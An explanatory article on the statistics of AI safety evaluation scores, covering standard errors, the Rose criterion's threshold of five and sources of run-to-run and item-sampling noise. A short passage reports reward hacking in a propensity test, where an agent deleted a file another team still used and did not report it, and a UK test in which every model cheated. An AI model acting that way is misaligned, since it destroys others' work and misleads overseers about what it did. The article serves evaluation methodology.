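# Telling signal from noise in AI safety evaluations: the signal-to-noise ratio and a threshold of five

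## What a safety evaluation score measures

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or how often it behaves badly. The company that built the model, or sometimes an outside group, gives it a set of tasks, grades the results and averages the grades into a single score. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and rely on them to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

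The score is never exact. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model will usually score a little higher or lower if it takes the same test again. A new set of equally suitable questions would also change the score. Readers of AI results are mostly used to ignoring this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of evaluations, describes a "highest number is best" mentality in which researchers print the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether it could be due to luck. This does little harm on a school mathematics benchmark, but it could do more when the score concerns help with biological weapons.

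### From items to a score

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a typical case. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety produced it to measure a model's knowledge of virology with multiple-choice questions that include images. The AI developer Anthropic ran it on Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model, and reported a score of 0.58 in the model's *System Card* (2026).

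Each question in the test is an item. The evaluator wants to know how the model would do on virology questions of that kind in general, including those not in the test. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, calls this larger pool the "question universe". The items are a sample from it, much as the people in an opinion poll are a sample of voters.

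The model then attempts the items. One attempt at one item is a trial, and one complete pass through all the items is a run. Developers train their released models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure, so testing a released model would make it look less capable than it is. Anthropic therefore ran several of its biological tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, with those safeguards removed.

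Next, a grader marks each trial as a pass or a fail. A few lines of code can grade multiple-choice items by comparing the model's choice with an answer key. Written answers need a human expert or another language model working from a marking scheme, and a language model can grade badly. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state whether they compared an automatic grader with human graders or with other automatic ones.

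The score is the average of the marks. If a test had 100 items and the model made two runs, there would be 200 trials, and 116 passes would give a score of 0.58, or 58 percent. (A gap between 58 and 60 percent is a gap of two percentage points, or "points" for short.)

Some evaluations are more complicated. Another test required Mythos 5.1 to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening systems of gene synthesis companies. The test set five criteria for each of ten target viruses, and the model met all five for one virus. Other tests give partial credit. But the basic pattern is to score each trial as pass or fail and average the results, which makes the error calculations easy to follow.

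### What a model can do and what it does

The VCT is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which measures whether a model has knowledge or skill that could do serious harm if misused. A high score means that anyone who gets past the safeguards can get that knowledge from the model, even though the released model may not share it otherwise. This is why the testers want the model to perform at its best.

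A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves badly when it could behave well. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that fools the scoring system and leaves the real job undone. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one case from the test, in which an AI agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The reward hacking rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

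The rate matters here because a yes-or-no result may not separate the models at all. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models, and all five cheated.

### The two questions

People mostly want to use scores like these to determine whether two models differ or whether a model is above or below a level considered dangerous.

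On VCT, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 ranked in opposite orders before and after a recent update to the test. Under the updated version, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, which suggests that Mythos 5 knows slightly more virology. The newer Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Under the older version, Mythos 5 had scored 0.56 and Opus 5 had scored 0.59. Some of the reversal may come from the update itself, which added support for the newer models' thinking and effort settings, so chance need not explain all of it. Anthropic judged that the deviations did not reflect meaningful differences in dangerous capability. That seems right, and it implies that a gap of three or four points on this test is too small to interpret.

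To answer the question about danger, the developer needs to fix a line in advance. In Miller's view, a score on its own usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly beside the scores of other models. A danger threshold instead lets the developer compare the score with a fixed number. On the VCT, Anthropic treats a result as notable if the model at least matches the human expert average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 is so far above this that no plausible amount of noise could change the conclusion. The result is much closer on two longer virology tasks in the same system card, which test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus from beginning to end. The threshold there is 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.87 on one task and 0.81 on the other. Comparing 0.81 with 0.80 is not enough to tell whether the model is really above the threshold on the second task.

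A threshold can also help show that a dangerous capability is absent. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores would "rule in" a capability, giving high confidence that the model has it, and which would "rule out" the capability. Their example uses a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting on which human novices, people with at most an undergraduate science degree, score 60 percent. A score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A score of 60 percent or higher would be only some evidence that the model has the ability, and the developer would have to test further. The developer could therefore skip further testing of a model that scored below 60 percent only by chance.

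### What depends on the answers

Safeguards and access both depend on safety evaluation scores. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold called CB-1 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop new weapons. When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it adds filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, controls on who may be exempt from the filters, a bug bounty programme for people who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model.

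These judgements also affect who can use which version of a model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everybody, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

Comparisons between models also inform decisions about thresholds. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic placed the new model below CB-2, in part because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which the company had already judged to be below that threshold. This reasoning is sensible only if the tests could have detected a difference that mattered.

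Anthropic weighs automated tests together with expert reviews and trials with human participants, rather than letting a single score decide. The 0.81 changed nothing by itself, because the company had already been treating earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities out of caution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) says more bluntly that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good and agrees that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell how high a number would have triggered the threshold. Since these judgements still use scores as evidence, whoever makes them has to know how much a score could have moved by chance.

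### How far off a score can be

If a model would pass half of all the trials anyone could give it, and an evaluator gives it 100, it will pass exactly 50 only about one time in twelve. A fair coin tossed 100 times has the same chance of landing heads exactly 50 times. It is more useful to know how far from 50 the number of passes typically falls.

A single trial scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model passes half the time, its long-run average is 0.5, and every result is 0.5 above or below that. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of single measurements from their average, is therefore 0.5. For a model with pass rate p, the standard deviation of one trial is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at a pass rate of 50 percent and shrinks towards either end. At 90 percent it is 0.3.

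An average of many trials is steadier than one trial, because lucky passes and unlucky fails partly cancel. They do not cancel completely. Over 100 trials the number of passes typically misses its expected value by 5. Over 10,000 trials it typically misses by 50, which is more passes but a much smaller share of the total: half a percent, where it had been 5 percent. The typical error of an average is its standard error, and for n independent trials it equals the standard deviation of one trial divided by the square root of n. For pass/fail scores this gives the formula in Miller's paper:

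standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The evaluator does not know the true pass rate, so they use the observed score as p. With 50 passes in 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the evaluation were repeated many times with 100 fresh trials each, a model with a true pass rate of 50 percent would score between 45 and 55 percent about seven times in ten, and outside 40 to 60 percent less than one time in twenty.

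Suppose a second model takes the same kind of test and passes 52 trials out of 100, compared with 50 for the first. This 2-point gap doesn't show that either model is better, because each score has a standard error of 5 points. Two models with the same true pass rate of one half would score at least 2 points apart more than four times in five.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Running 400 trials brings it down from 5 points to 2.5, and reaching half a point takes 10,000. Ordinary benchmarks vary widely in size. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 items, while MATH, a mathematics test, has 5,000. For a model that passes half the items in a single run, the standard error would be 3.9 points on HumanEval and 0.7 on MATH.

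All this assumes independent trials. Ten runs through the same 100 items make 1,000 trials, but these are not 1,000 separate draws from all possible questions, and Miller warns against calculating the error as if they were. Repeated runs reduce only some kinds of noise in an evaluation score.

### The proposal

The signal is the gap between two models, or between a model and a danger line, and the noise is the standard error of that gap. A common convention, which Miller also uses, is the 95 percent confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. By that convention, a gap of about twice the noise is large enough to act on. The proposal tested here is much stricter. It requires the signal to be about five times the noise, the ratio at which a feature in an image is reliably visible according to the Rose criterion.

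On the imaginary troubleshooting test, a score below 60 percent counts as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous skill. Suppose the test has 100 independent trials. If the gap between the score and the 60 percent line must be at least twice the noise, a model with 50 passes qualifies, because its score is 10 points below the line and has a standard error of 5 points. If the gap must be at least five times the noise, the model can pass no more than 36 trials, which puts its score 24 points below the line with a standard error of 4.8 points.

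## The signal-to-noise ratio and where the threshold of five comes from

Engineers and scientists use "signal-to-noise ratio" for several different quantities. The threshold of five applies to only one of them, so anyone who uses the threshold has to calculate that ratio.

### Ratios that share a name

In electronics, the signal-to-noise ratio is usually the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Power grows with the square of the voltage, so a signal with five times the typical noise voltage has a power ratio of 25, or 14 on the logarithmic decibel scale. The five in the Rose criterion is a ratio of sizes, like the voltage ratio here. Reading it as a power ratio would lower the threshold to a signal only about 2.2 times as large as the noise.

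People who work with images often define the signal-to-noise ratio as the average brightness divided by its standard deviation. Standards for film and camera sensitivity use such a ratio, with 10 counting as acceptable and 40 as excellent. This definition suits photon counts and other quantities that cannot fall below zero, but it makes little sense for temperatures in degrees Celsius. A thermometer whose readings scatter by one degree would have a ratio of 20 in a warm room and zero in melting ice, although it is equally precise in both.

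An evaluation score cannot fall below zero either, so its average divided by its standard deviation is a meaningful quantity, but it doesn't measure how far the score is from the danger line. A model that passes 50 out of 100 trials has a score of 50 percent and a standard error of 5 points, so the score is ten times its noise. That shows only that the model's pass rate is not zero. If the danger line is at 60 percent, the relevant quantity is the 10-point gap between the score and the line, which is only twice the noise. The numerator of Rose's ratio is a gap of this kind.

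### Counting photons

Albert Rose was an American physicist who developed television camera tubes at the electronics company RCA. Camera tubes, photographic film and eyes all work by catching photons, the particles of light, and few photons come from a dim scene. Rose's 1946 paper, *A Unified Approach to the Performance of Photographic Film, Television Pickup Tubes*, compared all three with an ideal device, limited only by the fact that light arrives as separate photons. For such a device, the required scene brightness rises with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio the viewer demands.

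The square comes from the way photons arrive. They land independently and at random, so the number reaching a patch of the picture varies between exposures. This number follows a Poisson distribution, so if its average is N, its standard deviation is √N. The number of passes in an evaluation also varies with the square root of the number of trials, by 5 in 100 trials and by 50 in 10,000.

Suppose a uniform background sends n photons, on average, to each unit of area, and a feature covers an area A. Without the feature, that area would receive nA photons, with a standard deviation of √(nA). If the feature is brighter than its surroundings by a fraction C, which imaging researchers call its contrast, it adds CnA photons. Rose's ratio is the extra photons divided by the noise in the background:

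Rose ratio = CnA / √(nA) = C × √(nA)

If a patch receives 10,000 background photons on average, the standard deviation is 100, so a feature needs 500 extra photons, a contrast of 5 percent, to reach a ratio of five. The average-over-standard-deviation ratio for the same patch is 100 without the feature and about 102 with it, so a viewer who relied on that ratio would hardly notice the feature.

The formula also implies that a feature with half the contrast needs four times as many photons to reach the same ratio. Researchers who take X-ray images of cells still make this calculation, because each extra photon damages the cell a little more. *Dose Constraints for High-Resolution Imaging of Biological Specimens* (2025) calculates the ratio as the contrast times the square root of the photon count, and requires it to meet the "widely-adopted" Rose criterion.

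Area matters as much as brightness. If we divide the patch of 10,000 photons into 100 pixels, each pixel receives 100 photons with a standard deviation of 10. The 5 percent feature adds only 5 photons to each pixel, so the ratio in a single pixel is 0.5, but a viewer who takes in the whole patch still gets a ratio of five. *Assessment of intraocular foreign body using high resolution 3D ultrasound imaging*, a study of how well ultrasound shows objects lodged in the eye, reports both quantities. It calls the single-pixel version the contrast-to-noise ratio and multiplies it by the square root of the object's area in pixels to get Rose's ratio, the only one of the two that has to exceed five.

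Arthur Burgess, a medical imaging researcher who re-examined Rose's work in 1999, warned against judging an imaging system by its single-pixel ratio. Evaluators can make the same mistake by comparing a gap with the standard deviation of a single trial. For a pass/fail trial, that standard deviation can be as high as 50 points, and a 5-point gap then has a ratio of only 0.1. Over 10,000 such trials, if they are independent, the standard error of the score is half a point, and the same gap measured against a fixed line has a ratio of ten. The threshold of five can only apply to the ratio that uses the standard error.

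### Where Rose got the number

The formula gives a ratio for every feature, faint or bright, but people have to look at pictures to find out at which ratios a feature is visible. Rose's estimates in the 1940s ranged from 3 to 7. In 1948 Rose fitted the constant to viewers' reports of what they could make out and settled on about five.

Decades later, Rose and Weimer (1989) published a picture in *Physical Limits to the Performance of Imaging Systems* that lets readers try this themselves. They started with a field of randomly scattered dots, each standing for one photon, and removed the dots that fell under a test pattern of black disks and a diagonal bar. They found that a disk became clearly visible once it removed about 25 dots. The count in a patch that averages 25 dots has a standard deviation of 5, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 25/5, or five.

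The bar in the pattern is thinner than the smallest disks, but it is easier to see because the eye adds up the missing dots along its whole length. In one place, chance alone thinned out the dots enough to leave a dark spot that looks like another disk, which Rose and Weimer mark with arrows.

False spots like this one are the best reason for a threshold as high as five. Rose (1973), in *Vision*, reasoned that noise could pass for a feature in a great many places in a picture, and that a viewer wants fewer than one false alarm in the whole picture. Rose concluded that the signal would have to be four to five times the noise, using the example of a picture of 100,000 elements in which the feature could be as small as one element.

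We can check the arithmetic with the Gaussian distribution, the bell curve that large photon counts closely follow. If a viewer reported every element at least three standard deviations brighter than average, an empty picture would produce about 135 false alarms. A threshold of four would produce about 3, and at five the expected number is 0.03, or one false alarm in every 35 pictures. The expected number falls below one at a threshold of about 4.3, which is within Rose's range.

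Nave (2020), in *The achievable resolution for X-ray imaging of cells*, concludes that the right threshold depends on how many places someone searches. Someone who already knows which spot to check can use a lower one. Nave suggests that a threshold of 5.01 across 100,000 elements gives about the same risk of a false signal as a threshold of 3 for a single spot. That calculation mistakenly uses 5,000 elements. With the full 100,000, the threshold would have to be about 5.6, but the conclusion still holds. Nave also notes that raising the threshold from three to five takes only about 2.8 times as many photons, because the number required grows with the square of the threshold. The same increase cuts the risk of a false alarm at any one spot by a factor of nearly 5,000.

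Nave nevertheless uses five throughout the rest of the paper, to be consistent with other researchers who use it. Most people probably use the number for the same reason. A safety team that compares two models on one test is not searching 100,000 places, so it would need its own reason for a threshold that high.

### Strict and lax viewers

Rose had relied on what viewers said they could see, which depends on how sure they want to be before they say it. For example, two viewers might search noisy images for a signal that could be in any of 400 locations. Each reports a signal whenever some location is brighter than average by more than a fixed cutoff, which is 5 standard deviations for the strict viewer and 4 for the lax one.

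Noise raises a real signal's measured strength as often as it lowers it, so a signal whose average strength equals the threshold will clear it half the time. The strict viewer therefore catches a signal with a ratio of five 50 percent of the time, while the lax viewer catches it 84 percent of the time.

To clear a cut 90 percent of the time, a signal has to be 1.28 standard deviations stronger than the cut. That means a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6.3 for the strict viewer and 5.3 for the lax one.

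The strict viewer misses more signals but raises fewer false alarms. If all the noise were in the image, a cut at 4 would produce a false alarm somewhere among the 400 locations in about one empty image in 80, and a cut at 5 in about one in 9,000. Human viewers would do worse, because their eyes and judgement add noise. Poludniowski, Titternes and Thor (2025), in *A practical approach to the spatial‐domain calculation of nonprewhitening model observers*, assume that for their simulated viewers of medical scans this internal noise is as large as the noise in the image, which lowers the effective signal-to-noise ratio by about 30 percent.

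### Other people's thresholds

Researchers today give different values for the Rose criterion. In 2026, *On Determination Method for Resolution of Secondary Electron Images*, a paper on electron microscopy, gave it as a ratio of four or more. *Resolution–noise characteristics of common FDK filter kernels*, a paper from the same year on small X-ray scanners, gave it as three.

Some of the variation in the threshold has good causes. *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and contrast definition on the sensitivity assessment*, a study of fluorescence imaging, gives the usual range as three to five and lists some factors that affect it, including the object's shape, the sharpness of its edges, the viewing distance and the viewer's experience. It also notes that Rose was studying human vision, and suggests that software could work with a lower threshold. For its own measurements, it uses a ratio of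 two instead of Rose's criterion because this corresponds to 95 percent confidence.

The threshold also depends on how a computer reconstructs the image from the raw data. *Silicon-photomultiplier-based PET/CT reduces the minimum detectable activity of iodine-124* tested medical scanners on small spheres containing a radioactive tracer, and sorted the spheres by whether they could be detected in the images. The dividing line fell at a ratio of 5 for two reconstruction methods and at 8 for a third. This is probably because the third method produces images with less visible noise, which raises the calculated ratio without making the spheres equally easier to see. The threshold of five may therefore not hold for a different kind of measurement, since it did not hold for all three methods even within one study of one type of scanner.

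### What has to be true for the formula to work

Burgess showed that Rose's formula is a very good approximation to the performance of an ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the information in the image. The approximation holds only if the observer knows exactly what the signal and background look like and the noise at one point is unrelated to the noise at the next. The contrast must also be low, and the photon counts must be large enough to follow a Gaussian curve. Burgess recommended the formula for rough calculations, with care.

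A known signal has a known size, shape and position. An observer who has to search for a signal has more chances to mistake noise for it, and Rose's 1973 argument addresses this problem.

An observer who does not know the background has to measure it, which adds noise. In the earlier example, the average background was known to be 10,000 photons, and 500 extra photons were enough. If the observer had to estimate the background from a neighbouring patch of the same size, the feature would need about 720 extra photons, because both patches have noise. Nave's calculations also compare two noisy measurements. In one of them, 200 nanometres of water lets through 97.84 percent of the X-rays, and replacing 10 nanometres of the water with protein reduces this to 96.64 percent. Telling the two apart at a ratio of five takes about 338,000 photons aimed at each spot. Similarly, an evaluator who compares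 a model's score with a second model's score has to count the noise in both, whereas a fixed danger line adds no noise.

When an observer adds up many pixels, their errors tend to cancel if the noise in each pixel is unrelated to the noise in the others. If neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors, there is less cancelling and the real noise is larger than the formula suggests. This often happens in modern scanners because their software smooths the image. Poludniowski and colleagues scanned a plastic model of an abdomen repeatedly to measure the noise directly, then compared the results with a standard shortcut that assumes the noise behaves the same way everywhere, with or without a feature. The two methods agreed for the simplest reconstructions. For heavily processed images, including some produced with deep learning, the shortcut gave higher estimates of detectability than the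 direct measurements.

Low contrast matters because Rose's ratio uses only the noise of the background, and a brighter patch has more photon noise. With 10,000 background photons and 500 extra, the standard deviation rises negligibly, from 100 to 102.5, but with 25 background photons and 25 extra, it rises from 5 to 7.1.

Imaging researchers have a more general measure, the detectability index, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). It is the difference between an observer's average response when a signal is present and when it is absent, in units of standard deviation. Poludniowski and colleagues note that it equals the signal-to-noise ratio only if the noise is the same in both cases. When it isn't, their signal-to-noise ratio uses the average of the two variances (the squares of the standard deviations). For the patch with 25 background and 25 extra photons, this gives 4.1, while Rose's formula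 gives five. Pass/fail scores have the same complication because the noise in a score depends on the pass rate.

The Gaussian condition is the most fragile of the five, because a threshold as high as five depends on the extreme tail of the curve. On a Gaussian curve, a result at least five standard deviations above average has a chance of about 3 in 10 million. For a patch that averages 25 photons, the equivalent result is 50 or more photons, and its true chance is about 7 in a million, some 24 times higher than the Gaussian figure. The Gaussian curve also gives 3 in 10 million for a result equally far below average, but the chance that the patch receives no photons is only about 1 in 70 billion. Counts of 50 and 0 both have a ratio of exactly five by Rose's formula, so with an average of 25 photons, a ratio of five does not correspond to any one level of risk. Small evaluations in which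 nearly every trial has the same result have a similar problem.

### A demand on the test, or a rule for reading it

People apply a threshold of five to a measurement in two quite different ways, and those who quote the criterion often confuse them.

The threshold of five can be a requirement for how sensitive the test must be. The evaluator decides how large an effect would matter and makes the test big enough that a true effect of that size equals five standard errors. This reading is closest to Rose's formula, because the extra photons in the formula are the average number a real feature adds, before noise affects the count.

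The threshold of five can also be a decision rule, under which the evaluator declares a difference only if the observed gap is at least five standard errors. *Detecting small low emission radiating sources* (2010) uses the number this way in a method for finding hidden radioactive material. The method traces detected particles back along straight lines and reports a source wherever the number of lines crossing a pixel exceeds the average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. A cut of five or more is enough, according to the paper. If r is the chance of a false alarm in one pixel, the chance of at least one false alarm among N pixels is 1 − (1 − r)^N. With a cut of five and 100,000 pixels, that is just under 3 percent.

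The difference matters because an observed gap is the true gap plus noise. The table gives both kinds of error for a single comparison, assuming Gaussian noise and counting only gaps in the direction the evaluator is looking for. (Looking in both directions doubles the false alarms.)

| Smallest observed gap that counts, in standard errors | False alarms when there is no true difference | Misses when the true difference is five standard errors |
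|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 50% |

As a decision rule, a threshold of five produces false alarms only about 3 times in 10 million, but it misses half of all true effects that are five standard errors in size. Effects would have to be 6.3 standard errors for the rule to catch 90 percent of them. If five is instead a requirement on the test, so that the effect of interest must be five standard errors, the evaluator can put the cut halfway, at 2.5, and will be wrong 0.6 percent of the time in each direction.

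In the imaginary troubleshooting test, with 100 trials and the line at 60 percent, the five-standard-error rule accepts a model as lacking the dangerous skill only if it passes 36 trials or fewer. A model whose true pass rate is 36 percent is far below the line, but it would fail to qualify nearly half the time because it would pass 37 trials or more. With the cut at 2.5 standard errors, the same model could pass up to 47 trials and still qualify, which it would do more than 99 percent of the time. Under that cut, a model whose true pass rate was exactly 60 percent would wrongly qualify less than 1 percent of the time.

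Treating five as a requirement for the test's sensitivity changes the number of trials needed. To recognise models that are 10 points below the line, the developer needs a standard error of 2 points, so that 10 points equals five standard errors. For a model that passes half the time, this takes 625 independent trials. The developer could then set the cut at 55 percent and expect about 6 errors in 1,000 on either side.

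Textbooks and reference works often say that a ratio of five lets a viewer distinguish features "with certainty". When a gap reaches that threshold, noise alone almost certainly did not produce it, provided that the noise estimate is right and the evaluator has not made a vast number of comparisons. Many smaller gaps may also be real, and in a safety evaluation one of them could mean that a model has become more dangerous than the one before it. To be nearly certain of avoiding both false alarms and missed effects, an evaluator needs a true effect of five standard errors and a threshold well below five. An observer with a d′ of five who sees two images, one with the signal and one without, will pick the wrong one only about once in 5,000 tries, but will miss the signal half the time if told to report nothing below five.

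## Sources of noise in an evaluation score

A signal-to-noise ratio is only as accurate as its estimate of the noise. Run-to-run noise is the variation in a score when the same model repeats the same items, and item-sampling noise is the variation that would come from using a different set of items. Repeating the test reduces only run-to-run noise, so anyone who wants a higher ratio needs to know which is larger.

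### Splitting the variance

Suppose each item i has its own pass rate pᵢ, the share of trials the model would pass if it attempted that item endlessly. The score estimates p̄, the average of these rates. A rule called the law of total variance splits the variance of a single trial on a randomly drawn item into two parts that add up:

total variance = variance of the item pass rates + average variance within an item

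For pass/fail items this becomes:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The variance in pass rates across items causes item-sampling noise, and the variance in scores across runs of the same item causes run-to-run noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first data noise and the second prediction noise.

The total noise depends only on the overall pass rate, so two tests with the same score can have the same total noise but completely different splits between item choice and run-to-run variation. A model that always passes 50 of 100 items and always fails the other 50 scores exactly 50 percent on every run, so all its noise comes from the choice of items. If the model instead has an even chance of passing each item, all the noise comes from variation between runs. The standard error of a single run is 5 points in both cases.

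Most tests fall in between. Say a model always passes 40 items, never passes another 40, and has an even chance on the remaining 20. Its run variance is 0.05 and its item variance is 0.20. With N items and R runs, the variance of the score is:

variance of the score = (item variance + run variance / R) / N

One run of the 100 items gives a standard error of 5 points. Averaging ten runs lowers it to 4.5, and further runs hardly help because item-sampling noise alone contributes 4.47 points. If the evaluator instead wrote another 100 items of the same sort and ran all 200 once, the standard error would be 3.5 points, with a fifth as many trials as the ten runs.

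### Estimating each part from repeated trials

To estimate the run variance, the evaluator has to run every item at least twice, because a single pass or fail does not show how often the model would pass that item. For each item, the evaluator takes the share of runs passed, p̂, computes p̂(1 − p̂), and multiplies by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs, to correct for having only a few runs. The run variance is the average of these values over all items. With five runs, an item passed four times has a value of 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2, and an item passed every time has a value of 0. With two runs, the run variance is half the share of items on which the runs disagree.

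To estimate the item variance, the evaluator computes the variance of the observed pass rates across items, then subtracts the run variance divided by R, the number of runs per item. Without this correction the estimate would be too high, because luck makes the observed rates differ even when the true rates are equal. The correction matters most when the item variance is small. In one of Wang's checks, which compared two models using five answers per question, omitting the correction produced errors of about 70 percent, even with 2,000 questions.

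Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, applied this method to 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6 percent, with a run variance of 0.054 and an item variance of 0.188. These figures imply a standard error of about 1 point for the same 99 problems and 4.5 points for problems of this kind in general. Treating the 495 trials as independent would give 2.2 points, about double the first figure and half the second.

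Many evaluators estimate run-to-run noise by taking the standard deviation of the complete run scores. Wang shows that this wastes information. In a simulation with 100 items, five runs and even odds on every trial, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one calculated item by item. However, the item-by-item method assumes that luck on one item is unrelated to luck on the next, so it misses anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a server fault. Complete run scores would reveal such a problem if it affected some runs and not others.

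### Which noise counts

If the evaluator only cares about the particular items in the test, run-to-run noise is all there is to count. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. In safety work, a developer might want to know whether an update has stopped 50 known attacks from working on a model. The developer isn't using those attacks to represent others, so there is no item-sampling noise.

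Most safety evaluations, however, use their items to represent a wider set of questions. The items in the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, represent virology questions in general, so any claim about a model's wider ability in virology has to account for both sources of noise.

The formula for item-sampling noise also assumes that the items are a random sample of some larger pool, which is rarely quite true. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from the website LeetCode, and they call the larger pool an idealisation. Experts who write dangerous-capability items by hand have an even less definite pool in mind. The calculated noise is still a better estimate than zero, but it doesn't account for topics the item writers never thought of.

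### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

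A model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the most likely token. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each addition rounds back down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Servers process many requests together and spread the arithmetic over many processors, so the order of the additions can change from one request to the next. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

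One changed token matters more when the model is working as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, and a different command brings back different information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by the same model, at temperature zero, to add a feature to the web framework Django. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, it went on to "search" for a piece of code in one attempt and to "check" the source code in the other. It then looked in a single file in the first attempt and a whole directory in the second. In the first, it put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the second it solved the task.

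### Sixty thousand attempts

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these accidents affect a complete score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests that check each solution. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results, and tested each combination at its usual temperature and at zero. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

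The table shows the average score and the standard deviation of single-run scores.

| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature: average (standard deviation) | Temperature zero: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
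| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4 to 26.4 percent at its usual temperature. A researcher who ran it once before a change and once after could easily see a 2-point improvement by chance.

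Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the noise. The standard deviation was no lower than at the usual temperature in any of the six configurations run at zero, and it was above 1.5 points in three of them. Some of the apparent increases may be chance, because ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value. Runs did stay identical for longer at temperature zero. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the typical pair of runs first differed at token 56, compared with token 5 at the usual temperature, but both points are very early in an agent's work.

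Setting the temperature to zero also changed what the test measured. DeepSWE-preview's score fell 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. An evaluator who used this setting to get steadier results on a dangerous-capability test could therefore make a model look much less capable than it is.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier, because an early difference between runs has more time to grow. That is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones. The models they tested are also far weaker than today's best. A model that solved nearly every task would have less run-to-run noise on this test, because its result would vary between runs on only a few tasks.

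### Agents outside programming

*MultiVerse* (2026) tested tool-using agents on 23,760 combinations of model, task and harness (another word for scaffold), with three runs of each. In 32.6 percent of the combinations, the three pass/fail results were not all the same. In those cases, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs of the same combination would disagree about 22 percent of the time overall. The run variance is half of that, or 0.11. On a test of 100 such tasks, this would give run-to-run noise of 3.3 points for a single run.

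Some evaluations have no separate items to average over. In *Business Arena* (2026), agents trade in a simulated marketplace, and each model went through the simulation ten times. Consistent differences between the models explained 63 percent of the variance in single-run results, and the rest came from variation between runs of the same model. Averaging five runs per model would raise the share explained by the models to 89 percent, and averaging ten would raise it to 94 percent. These percentages depend on which models are compared, and would be lower for models with similar abilities. They also apply to only one simulated market, so they don't show how the models would rank in a different one.

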